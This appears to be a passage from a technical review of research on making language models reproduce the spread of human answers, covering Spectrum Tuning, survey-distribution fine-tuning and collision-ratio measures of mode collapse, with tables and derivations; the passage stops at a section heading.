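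| Chance of the next colour, % | Red | Blue | Orange | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mix, at any point | 8 | 15 | 31 | 46 |
| Unknown mix, before any draw | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Unknown mix, after one yellow | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Unknown mix, after all six draws | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

Red still has a tenth of the probability even though it has not appeared. The model learns this kind of gradual updating from the later outputs in a training sequence, because it predicts each one after seeing the earlier ones. Its loss is higher if it ignores the examples or jumps to "always yellow" after the first ball.

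The examples are shuffled, so their order carries no information. One training task asks for random countries in Asia without replacement, and its outputs are the full list in random order. Any country is equally likely to come first, so the first output teaches the model a uniform distribution over the countries, while later outputs teach it not to repeat earlier ones. A user who sends the request many times separately relies only on the uniform distribution learned from the first output.

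### Steering a model with examples

Sorensen and colleagues call this ability *in-context steerability*, meaning that the model uses new information in the prompt to override what it would otherwise have predicted. They distinguish it from the more familiar practice of using examples to show a model what task to perform when it already has the necessary knowledge.

With examples in the prompt, instruction tuning often reduced accuracy on Spectrum Suite but mostly did not reduce general ability. Compared with the base models, the instruction-tuned models' accuracy on Spectrum Suite was significantly lower in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in 7. On eight tests of general ability, it was higher in 8 of 24 comparisons and lower in 2.

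The models differed much more in loss than in accuracy. In one test, they predicted how a person would answer a question from the World Values Survey after seeing up to 21 of that person's other answers. Gemma's accuracy was 42.1 percent for the base version, 40.4 percent for the instruction-tuned version and 42.6 percent for the Spectrum-tuned version. The losses, in the same order, were 1.50, 4.10 and 1.36, which correspond to typical probabilities of 22, 1.7 and 26 percent for the answer the person gave. The instruction-tuned version picked the right answer almost as often as the other two, but it was far too confident when it was wrong.

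Across five multiple-choice tasks and three models, Spectrum Tuning lowered the base model's loss in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy improved in 3, declined in 2 and was unchanged in the rest. Lower loss can also come from vaguer predictions. When the task was to predict which of three flights a traveller would choose, the tuned Llama's loss fell from 1.45 to 1.12, but giving each flight equal probability would have scored 1.10. Its accuracy fell from 42.0 to 33.4 percent, which is no better than chance.

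Sorensen's dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), builds on Spectrum Tuning with OptICL, a system for predicting individuals' subjective judgments. OptICL achieved the best results to date on that task.

Comparing base and instruction-tuned models doesn't show which part of instruction tuning causes the damage. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a controlled experiment on a related ability, which is how well models follow an explicit instruction to take a certain view. They trained models to prefer one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, though not all three on every model.

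The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt was neutral. With more training, they also chose it when told to answer from the opposite point of view. They increasingly failed even to identify which answer expressed the opposite view, so they mostly weren't refusing. Llama 3.1's ability to do either fell almost to zero.

A little more training on these recognition questions brought both abilities back above 90 percent, and the model largely kept its trained preference on neutral prompts. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery. Still, a model can have a strong default and remain steerable, so default preference and steerability need separate tests.

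### Distance from the target

To measure how well the models match target frequencies, Sorensen and colleagues used seven datasets that were not part of the training, most of them about human responses. The prompt contained a description and a question but no examples. They read the probability of each valid answer from the model, rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target. These are the results for Gemma:

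| Divergence from the target | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls from an urn | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.126 | 0.347 | 0.083 |
| Interest in reading a book | 0.063 | 0.328 | 0.051 |
| Opinion surveys by country | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Film ratings, good or bad | 0.032 | 0.134 | 0.032 |
| Guessing which numbers fit a hidden rule | 0.049 | 0.138 | 0.051 |
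| British residents' policy views | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |

Across the three models, Spectrum Tuning came closer to the target than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in 1. The average divergence was 0.083 for the base models, 0.228 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.069 for the Spectrum-tuned models. The base models therefore already had most of the advantage over the instruction-tuned ones. The paper states that instruction tuning made the match worse on every task, but in its own results for the urn task, the instruction-tuned Llama did better than the base version (0.086 against 0.124).

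The rescaling makes the base models look better than they would be in use. The base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, while the Spectrum-tuned models put more than 90 percent there. (The paper calls this share "coverage", and this report calls it validity.) If half of a model's answers are invalid, its total variation distance from the target is at least 0.5, however good the proportions among the valid answers are. The tuned model therefore improves on a base model mainly by answering the question reliably while keeping roughly the right proportions.

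### Yield and human judgments

The yield tests, which count the different valid answers in 100 samples, show the same pattern. They cover 22 short requests, such as "Generate a prime number" and "Car make and model". With only a description in the prompt, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers, against 6.2 for the instruction-tuned version. The Spectrum-tuned Llama averaged 37.4, against 24.0 for its instruction-tuned version. The Spectrum-tuned Qwen averaged 32.2, against 10.1 for the better of the other two Qwen versions.

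| Average yield per 100 samples, three models | Description only | Three examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Prompting a base model with a description and three examples comes close to the Spectrum-tuned result without any training. This is an easy option for anyone with access to a base model, but many developers of commercial models don't release theirs.

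None of these averages could reach 100, because some requests have few valid answers, such as the seven days of the week. Spectrum Tuning still had the highest yield in eight of nine combinations of model and prompt even when the researchers tried eight temperatures from 0.5 to 10 and took the best one for each model.

People had to judge the validity of responses to open-ended requests. The researchers took 100 prompts from *NoveltyBench* and 100 from Infinite-Chats, and drew four responses to each from the Gemma models. A response counted as valid if at least three of four annotators accepted it, and an automatic classifier identified duplicates. On the *NoveltyBench* prompts, the Spectrum-tuned model was valid more often than the base model, much more varied than the instruction-tuned one, and had a significantly higher yield than either.

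On Infinite-Chats, the tuned model did no better than the base model, although both had a higher yield than the instruction-tuned version. Many of the prompts set exact conditions, such as "In five words", which the tuned model often did not follow.

### Which parts of the method matter

Sorensen and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the method changed or removed. The divergence and yield below are again averages over the three models:

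| Version | Divergence from the target | Yield, description only | Yield, description and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Loss on the whole text, not only outputs | 0.075 | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Start from the instruction-tuned model | 0.069 | 33.4 | 45.2 |
| Format markers start with random values | 0.079 | 21.0 | 26.4 |
| Format markers start as ordinary brackets | 0.063 | 28.0 | 33.0 |
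| Base model in the same format, no training | 0.130 | 8.7 | 29.1 |

The data matter most, and the format alone does little. The format markers, which are special tokens that separate descriptions, inputs and outputs, do matter a lot for yield, though. A base model has never learned to use them, so the full method copies their initial values from the instruction-tuned model. Initializing them as brackets instead gave the best match to the target distributions but a much lower yield, which also suggests that variety and correct frequencies are different goals.

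The third row shows that mode collapse is reversible. Training from an instruction-tuned model reached the same average divergence as training from a base model, and nearly the same yield. The knowledge needed to give varied answers was apparently still in the instruction-tuned model, or easy to relearn.

The original runs also stopped too early, because a batch size of 2,048 allows only about 19 weight updates in one pass through 39,000 sequences. Cutting the batch size to 256, which allows about 150 updates, raised the description-only yield from 36.7 to 45.9 and lowered the divergence from 0.069 to 0.063. Multiple-choice accuracy rose by 7 percent in relative terms, but the loss rose by 9 percent, so the extra training made the models somewhat overconfident. At a batch size of 512, Llama's accuracy on the flight task recovered to 40.9 percent.

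### What a user gives up

On general tests, the Spectrum-tuned models perform like base models. The table shows averages over the three models. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat test in which a judge model compares each response with one from a reference model.

| Score, % | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 14.7 | 47.2 | 13.3 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 48.6 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
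| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 45.4 | 58.6 | 46.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.1 | 36.8 | 28.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 71.6 | 77.1 | 72.2 |

The instruction-tuned models also benefited from prompts and settings suited to chat models, but the gaps in chat and instruction following are too large for this to explain much of them. The base models never had these skills, and Spectrum Tuning doesn't teach them.

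The tuned models also lack safety training and try to follow any description. Sorensen and colleagues note that a developer with a more dangerous model would have to add refusals to the method. They tested no models with more than 14 billion parameters.

### Whether good chat and varied answers conflict

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best chat response and matching a distribution may fundamentally conflict. If so, developers would need to use separate models for the two purposes or combine models, for example by having a base model write drafts and an instruction-tuned model refine them.

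Many requests create no conflict. The target distribution for "What is the capital of France?" puts all its probability on Paris, and a model can consistently give that answer while still varying its answers when asked for a random city. A conflict arises when several answers are valid but raters prefer one. If the second-best answer scores 0.1 lower and the target gives it 40 percent of the responses, matching the target lowers the average score by 0.04. This loss is unavoidable, but it is small when the answers are about equally good.

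Actual models have lost far more variety than this reasoning requires. In the Olmo 3 family, Karouzos and colleagues found that both fully trained versions wrote better stories than the base model in over 97 percent of comparisons but had lost about 63 percent of its variety in meaning. The versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept almost all the variety but won only about half of the comparisons. None of these models was trained to preserve variety, so the results show a trade-off in current practice but don't establish that the trade-off is necessary.

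Other results from 2026 suggest that the trade-off depends on the training method. *Beyond Surface Alignment* compared several methods on story writing and found that an iterative version of DPO preserved some of the breadth that ordinary DPO removed. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* separates the choice of content from the writing. During pretraining, the model learns to produce short annotations of what a document contains, and later training leaves their distribution alone. The model can then sample an annotation from that varied distribution and write a polished response to fit it. This reduced the loss of variety to as little as a sixth of that under standard fine-tuning, but it requires changing pretraining.

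Dierking and colleagues instead add the target to the reward objective. Alongside the usual penalty of strength $\beta$, they add a second penalty, here called $\lambda$, on the KL divergence between the views a model expresses and the target mix. If ordinary training would produce view $s$ with probability $p(s)$ and the target is $q(s)$, the new optimum is

$$p^*(s)\propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}$$

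If the two penalties are equally strong, a 95/5 split and a 60/40 target produce a split of about 84/16. Strengthening the second penalty moves the result closer to the target. Responses that express the same view keep exactly the relative probabilities that ordinary training would have given them, so in theory the model can still favour the best-written version of each view.

In two preliminary experiments with a Llama 3 8B model, this method raised the reward on one value while moving the mix of views on another closer to its target. The practical version pools the model's answers to all relevant prompts before comparing them with the target, because estimating a separate distribution for each prompt would take many samples. Dierking and colleagues also consider the pooled mix the more natural goal for a deployed model. But with ten questions and a 60/40 target, a model could match the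 target by always taking one side on six questions and always taking the other on four, so repeating any one question would never produce a different view.

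## Fitting models to the spread of opinion in a population

A survey of thousands of people provides a target distribution for each question, and often for subgroups such as women, Republicans or people without a degree. The model's task is to predict what share of a group chooses each option. Accurate predictions would help researchers pilot a questionnaire, or decide which groups to sample more heavily, before they pay for the full survey.

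*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast et al., 2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset for this task with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each matching a group with its answers to a question. The training set has 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, a series of polls by the Pew Research Center, and covers 22 American groups defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion. The other 133 questions are used only for testing and come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

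Each prompt opens with a question about the group and its answer, such as "Which part of the United States do you currently live in?" and "South". An instruction to keep that answer in mind follows, and then the survey question with lettered options. Each letter is a single token, so the model's probabilities for the letters are its sampling distribution over the answers, apart from any probability on other tokens. Suh and colleagues trained these probabilities using LoRA and the same forward KL loss as in fine-tuning on exact target probabilities, but their targets were the real shares of the group that gave each answer, not probabilities calculated from a formula.

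### One question, two groups

Suppose half the adults in the city with the parks question are under 40, and the two halves answer as follows (the figures are invented):

| Share choosing each answer, % | More | The same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| 40 and over | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| Whole city | 60 | 30 | 10 |

A model that ignores the group label might predict 60/30/10 for both groups. Its KL divergence is then $0.75\ln 1.25+0.2\ln 0.67+0.05\ln 0.5=0.052$ for the younger group and 0.046 for the older one. As in Spectrum Tuning, gradient descent changes each option's score in proportion to the real share minus the predicted share. For the younger group, this difference is +0.15 for "more", −0.10 for "the same" and −0.05 for "less". The differences for the older group are exactly the opposite, so the changes cancel out unless the model treats the two prompts differently,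 and it can reduce the loss further only by using the label.

For evaluation, Suh and colleagues used Wasserstein distance, which in this example is $0.15+0.05=0.20$ steps for each group. Their published averages are small enough to suggest that they divided the distance by the length of the scale, which would make it 0.10 here.

### Results on surveys the models had not seen

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four base models and tested them on the General Social Survey and on OpinionQA, an existing set of about 500 contentious questions from 14 other Pew surveys. They compared fine-tuning with four prompts. Three described the group in different ways, and the fourth also showed the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table gives each model's result with the best prompt.

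| Distance from the group's real answers | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| OpinionQA, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey, best prompt | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, fine-tuned | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

Giving every option an equal share produces a distance from the real answers of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, and prompting the smaller Llama models did hardly better. Resampling the real respondents gives a distance of about 0.03, which is roughly the best score possible. The tuned models' distance is still about three times that.

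The abstract reports a reduction in distance of up to 46 percent, but the figures in the table give 32 to 40 percent on OpinionQA and 34 to 42 percent on the General Social Survey. In a different calculation, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B closed an average of 46.7 percent of the gap between the prompted model and the resampled respondents, which is close to the abstract's figure.

Most of the improvement over prompting came from training on whole distributions. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B only on each group's most popular answer, its distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, barely better than prompting. Training on the exact share of each answer reduced the distance to 0.106. Repeating each answer in proportion to its frequency worked nearly as well, at 0.107, but needed 100 times as many examples. Another baseline, Modular Pluralism, combines models trained on text from different communities.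 It picked the most popular answer more often than a prompted model did, but its distance was 0.285, worse than giving every answer an equal share.

Starting from an instruction-tuned model only slightly worsened the result on OpinionQA. The chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.308 before training, because it put most of its probability on a single letter, and 0.109 after. On the General Social Survey, it scored 0.148 after training, compared with 0.121 for the tuned base model.

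The gains extended to groups absent from the training data, such as age bands, where training closed 38 to 55 percent of the gap. They were smaller for Orthodox Christians (30 percent) and for people whose race the survey records as "other" (28 percent). The gains also varied by topic. For Llama 2 7B, the distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 on a survey about trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on one about guns, a topic no training survey covered.

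A model could achieve much of this by learning how Americans in general answer surveys, without learning anything about groups. To test for this, Suh and colleagues compared the predictions for one group with the real answers of another. People with similar education give similar answers. The differences between predictions and answers did not follow this pattern for the base model, but they did for the tuned model, even though its training included only two of the six education levels.

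### Countries, new questions and later years

The evidence that models use the group label is weaker for countries. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used nearly the same method on the World Values Survey. They trained seven models on 46 countries and 150 questions, and held back the African countries, a set of medium-income countries and some of the questions. Their score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. As a control, they replaced the country in each test prompt with another chosen at random. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

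| Similarity to the country's real answers | Untuned | Tuned, wrong country named | Tuned, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-income countries, training questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Medium-income countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

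Training helped in every row, but on average over the seven models, about three quarters of the gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country. On new questions, naming the right country instead of a wrong one added only 0.02 to 0.03 for this model. The tuned models had therefore mainly learned how people anywhere tend to answer such questions. Shuffling the answer options lowered this model's average from 0.82 to 0.78, about as much as naming the wrong country did. Cao and colleagues consider this effect small.

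New questions were harder than new countries for the Llama and Vicuna models. The scores that Cao and colleagues report for three distilled Qwen models don't show this pattern, although they say it holds for every model. The gains also carried over to Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, where Llama's similarity rose from 0.62 to 0.77 for ten countries from the training set and from 0.61 to 0.76 for countries outside it.

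Even after training, predictions differed less from country to country than the real answers did. For the instruction-tuned Llama, training made predictions more similar across countries. A model can thus get closer to the average country's distribution while understating how much countries disagree.

Neither project provides direct evidence that the gains last into later years. Cao and colleagues used a single wave of the World Values Survey, from 2017 to 2022. In SubPOP, 12 of the 14 Pew surveys used for testing are older than any of the training surveys, and the General Social Survey questions date from 2022, within the training period. Suh and colleagues list changing opinions over time as an open problem.

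### Stating a group's opinions and sampling them

Models that haven't been trained on survey data again do better when they state the percentage of people who would give each answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways to obtain a group's distribution from a model: reading its probabilities for a single answer, asking for a sequence of 30 answers, and asking for percentages. The comparison used American and international opinion questions, plus new data on how likely people were to read each of 235 books.

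GPT-4's average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.550 when measured from its single-answer probabilities. Giving every option an equal share scored 0.363, which is better than the single-answer probabilities. Some of the error in the sequences is unavoidable, because 30 random draws from the human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. Adjusting the temperature reduced GPT-4's single-answer distance to 0.273 but hardly helped Llama 3 70B.

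Meister and colleagues call the single-answer probabilities misleading because they understate how much information a model has about a group. But these probabilities accurately show what a user will get when requesting one answer per call.

Even the stated percentages were only slightly better than human guesses. On the American and book questions, GPT-4 was off by 0.204, while crowd workers estimating other people's opinions were off by 0.250. As Meister and colleagues point out, people are poor judges of what the other party thinks, and their guesses would not be a sound basis for a social survey.

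The book data also show how a group label can produce a stereotype. Models told to answer as Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a book 25 percent of the time and "very unlikely" 13 percent of the time, compared with 12 and 33 percent for real Democrats. Five examples of the group's real answers to similar questions greatly reduced this error. Suh and colleagues cite work by Angelina Wang and others on stereotyped predictions for underrepresented groups as a reason to train on surveys. In their results, errors fell for all 22 training groups, but a model with a smaller average error could still stereotype a group on particular questions.

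### Models trained on human behaviour

Training on human choices can reverse the advantage of stated distributions, though the best evidence for this comes from one model. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, tested 20 models on economic games, a personality questionnaire and related tasks, none of which are opinion polls. Six of the models were specially trained on human behaviour. To get a sampled distribution, the researchers usually prompted a model with information about one person at a time and pooled the answers, so some of the spread can come from differences between the prompts. To get a stated distribution, they asked one question about the whole population.

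The table shows Wasserstein distances for two of the nine tasks. Game moves are on a scale of 0 to 100, and questionnaire answers, which the models predicted from a person's demographics, are on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Distance from human answers | Game moves: sampled | Game moves: stated | Questionnaire: sampled | Questionnaire: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
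| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| OSim-8B (trained on human interactions) | 21.9 | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Socrates-Qwen-14B-DPO (trained on social-science data) | 20.0 | 10.2 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| Centaur-70B (trained on psychology experiments) | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they stated it than when they were sampled. Centaur-70B ranked second when sampled, but last of the 17 models that Huang and colleagues also asked to state distributions. It did better on all nine tasks when sampled, probably because it was trained only to make individual choices and had no practice writing out probabilities.

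Huang and colleagues describe this reversal as a tendency of behaviour-trained models, but for the other three such models, the stated distributions are closer to the human ones in about half of cases (14 of 27). Across all 17 models, the two rankings are moderately correlated (0.51), so models that sample a population well also tend to describe it fairly well.

Centaur also preserved more of the variation between people than leading general-purpose models did. The standard deviation of its answers averaged 93 percent of the human figure, compared with 53 to 70 percent for those models. However, some of them predicted the population's average more accurately, and Centaur ranked 18th of 20 at predicting what a particular person would do.

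Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B on 649,394 examples of games, questionnaires and research papers. The models' predictions of population distributions improved by 46 to 63 percent, but their predictions for individuals improved by only 4 to 12 percent. The training data excluded the people in the test set, though most of the tasks were the same.

### Correct totals with the wrong people behind them

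A simulated survey can have the right share for every answer and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose 75 percent of people under 40 want more spending on parks, 40 percent would accept a tax rise, and everyone who would accept the tax rise also wants the spending. If a program draws the two answers independently, only $0.75\times0.40=30$ percent of the simulated people hold both views, instead of 40 percent. Another 10 percent accept the tax rise without wanting more spending, which nobody in the real group does. SubPOP and the study by Cao and colleagues score each question separately, so their measures cannot detect this error.

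Asking a model to play specific people doesn't guarantee that it will reproduce the relationships between personal characteristics and opinions either. Political scientists had ChatGPT 3.5 answer as 7,530 real respondents to American election surveys and rate their feelings towards various groups. The average ratings were fairly close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little. When the researchers used personal characteristics to predict the ratings, 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and 32 percent of those had the opposite sign. Someone using the simulated data to plan a study of partisan hostility would have concluded that 33 people were enough, when nearly ten times as many were needed based on the real data.

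The model and the prompts in that experiment are old, but the objection applies to any evaluation based only on totals. Ku, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, argue that comparing distributions can confuse pattern matching with coherent predictions about a person. They propose a test that starts from each respondent's answers to one set of questions. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 underrepresented minority opinions, and that accuracy at one level of demographic detail did not carry over to others. For instance, a model may accurately predict the opinions of women as a whole but not those of older and younger women separately.

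Predicting individuals is only one way to judge simulated data. In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026), Xie, Liang and colleagues argue that it should approximate the population's statistics as a representative survey does, including statistics beyond the share choosing each answer. They compared 15 models with seven real surveys on five types of statistical pattern and found limitations when the prompts gave little information about each person. They also report preliminary evidence that specialized training makes the patterns more realistic.

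Ma and Powell found that GPT-4o could reproduce the correlations between people's attitudes and predict one attitude from others, even when the topics seemed to have little in common. A simulator could use this ability by keeping a person's earlier answers in the prompt when it generates the next one. SubPOP's prompts contain only a group label, so the model cannot keep one person's answers consistent.

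Simulated answers alone often give biased estimates, so researchers can also use a small human sample to correct the simulated totals. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) studies how such corrections work alongside prompting and fine-tuning. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, a 2026 paper on generating coherent sets of answers, warns in its ethics statement that synthetic responses may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

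### Effects on general ability

Neither Suh and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues measured whether the training damaged other abilities, such as arithmetic, conversation or following instructions. Cao and colleagues say their models are usable only for predicting survey answers. Their loss compares the probabilities of the option letters only with one another, so it doesn't penalize a model for putting probability on invalid outputs.

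*BehaviorBench* includes a limited check of other models' abilities, using multiple-choice questions from an economics contest. Centaur-70B answered 37.7 percent correctly, compared with 65.8 percent for the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B. Two Socrates models trained by supervised fine-tuning scored zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that they no longer gave readable answers. A version of the larger one trained with DPO scored 70.3 percent. These results don't compare the same model before and after training, so they don't show how much ability the training removed.

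## How much target data it takes to correct the spread of answers

Human answers cost money to collect, so anyone fine-tuning a model on them needs to know how many are enough. Krsteski and colleagues call the number needed unpredictable. Skobelev and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning four small models on between eight and several million survey answers and tracking how varied the models' answers became.

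Their results also bear on a dispute about the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) write in *SED-SFT* that this loss often causes mode collapse. Skobelev and colleagues argue that the loss has no inherent tendency to cause it, and that a model trained on enough samples from a target distribution becomes about as varied as the target.

### Collision probability and the collision ratio

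If someone draws two answers independently from the same distribution, the chance that they are the same is the collision probability:

$$C(P)=\sum_y P(y)^2$$

The collision probability, the chance that two sampled answers match, is $4\times0.25^2=0.25$ for four equally likely answers. If a model gives those answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is $0.49+0.03=0.52$. The *collision ratio* is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. Here it is about 2.1, so the model's answers match roughly twice as often as they should. The inverse of a collision probability is an effective number of choices, which is 4 for the target and about 1.9 for the model.

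A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates *over-dispersion*, where the model's answers are more varied than the target. On the parks question, the 60/30/10 target has a collision probability of 0.46. A model that always answers "more" has a ratio of 2.2, while one that gives each answer a third of the time has a ratio of 0.72.

Long texts almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues replace the exact match with a similarity score between 0 and 1 and average it over pairs of texts.

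### Why the error can go either way

Suppose a developer repeats the same fine-tuning many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. The model's probability $Q(y)$ for an answer then varies from run to run. Let $b(y)$ be the bias, which is the average of $Q(y)$ minus the target $P(y)$. The average of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its average, so

$$\mathbb E[C(Q)]=\sum_y \mathrm{Var}\,Q(y)+\sum_y\bigl(P(y)+b(y)\bigr)^2$$

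Expanding the square and subtracting $C(P)$ gives the expected gap:

$$\mathbb E[C(Q)]-C(P)=\underbrace{\sum_y \mathrm{Var}\,Q(y)}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sum_y b(y)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{2\sum_y P(y)\,b(y)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

The variance comes from random differences in which answers are sampled. If six people answer a question that has three equally common answers, the counts might be 4, 1 and 1, or 1, 4 and 1. The most common answer differs between these samples, but both are more repetitive than the target. Squared bias measures the systematic error that remains after averaging over many runs. Neither term can be negative, so both push the model towards collapse.

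The alignment term is positive when the average model gives too much probability to answers that are common in the target, and negative when it gives them too little. A model can be over-dispersed on average only if this term is negative and larger in magnitude than the other two combined. If every run on the parks question gave each of the three answers a probability of one third, the variance would be 0, the squared bias 0.127 and the alignment term −0.253. The gap would be −0.127, which equals 0.333 minus 0.46.

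The claim that fine-tuning has no built-in pull therefore needs a qualification. A method without any bias still produces slightly too much repetition from a finite sample. For someone who simply counts $n$ answers and uses the observed shares, the expected ratio is

$$1+\frac{N-1}{n}$$

where $N$ is the target's effective number of choices. In the six-person example, this is 1.33. When the target gives every available option the same probability, the alignment term is always zero, so any error at all makes the model more repetitive. Over-dispersion is possible only when the target is uneven or the model gives answers outside it.

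### How the training loss limits the gap

Collision probability is the average of a score that is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Switching from one distribution to another can change the average of such a score by at most their total variation distance. If $P^2$ is the distribution of independent pairs from $P$, then

$$|C(P)-C(Q)|\le \mathrm{TV}(P^2,Q^2)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P^2\|Q^2)}=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$$

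The second step uses Pinsker's inequality, and the last step holds because a pair of independent draws has twice the KL divergence of a single draw. The proof also works for any similarity score between 0 and 1.

In the four-answer example, the KL divergence is $0.25\ln(0.25/0.7)+0.75\ln(0.25/0.1)=0.43$. The gap can therefore be at most 0.66, and it is actually 0.27. If training reduced the divergence to 0.01, the gap could be at most 0.1 and the ratio at most 1.4.

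Supervised fine-tuning minimizes this divergence plus a constant, so the collision gap must approach zero as the loss on the whole population approaches its minimum. Preference training does not guarantee this, because its optimum can be concentrated on a few answers.

The bound is much less useful for long answers, because the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. With an average divergence of 0.01 per token, a 100-token answer has a total divergence of 1. The bound then allows a gap of 1, which is the largest gap possible.

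### Small transformers on invented languages

Skobelev and colleagues needed many repeated training runs and a target with known probabilities to measure the three terms. They invented two languages in which the next token depends on the previous 16, and for each language they trained 100 small transformers at each of 100 sample sizes.

In the first language, the models started from random weights, which made their output far too varied, with an average collision ratio of 0.24. Their output was still too varied after training on the smallest samples, of about 32,000 sequences. For most of the larger sample sizes, variance and squared bias outweighed the alignment term, and the output was too repetitive.

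In the second language, the researchers first taught each model to favour 32 common tokens, which gave an average ratio of 5.2. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, the ratio was still 4.5. By then the alignment term was negative, and the excess repetition came from the other two terms, mainly the variance. The alignment term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and accounted for at most 31 percent of the excess.

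In these experiments, limited data led to both collapse and over-dispersion, but more often to collapse. The two setups also used different languages and model sizes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

### Answers to three social surveys

The second experiment used the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of political attitudes. Each prompt describes a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, then asks a question with lettered options. Each training example is one real respondent's answer, and training uses the ordinary loss. The researchers calculated the model's collision probability from its probabilities for the option letters, rescaled to sum to one. For people, they used the share of pairs of different respondents who gave the same answer.

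Every combination of question and demographic group with at least 60 respondents has its own ratio, making about 34,000 ratios across the three surveys. Each cell of the table shows the median ratio before training, the highest median at any training size, and the median with all the training data.

| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 / 1.95 / 1.00 | 2.42 / 1.92 / 1.00 | 2.05 / 1.95 / 0.99 |
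| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 / 2.19 / 1.01 | 2.92 / 2.72 / 1.01 | 2.53 / 2.43 / 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 / 1.18 / 1.00 | 2.02 / 1.76 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 1.97 / 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 / 2.22 / 0.99 | 1.04 / 1.39 / 1.02 | 1.10 / 1.34 / 1.01 |

Three of the four models began with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median stayed within 10 percent of 1 on every survey. This threshold comes from early-stopped checkpoints, while the table shows the models at the end of training. Qwen3.5-2B began close to 1 and got worse at first, so training on a small set can make the spread less accurate.

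On the General Social Survey, 3,000 examples are about eight answers for each of the 376 questions, from respondents in hundreds of demographic groups. That is too few for the models to have learned each group's opinions from its own answers. They more likely learned how spread out survey answers usually are, which is enough to correct the median ratio.

### Whether the frequencies are right too

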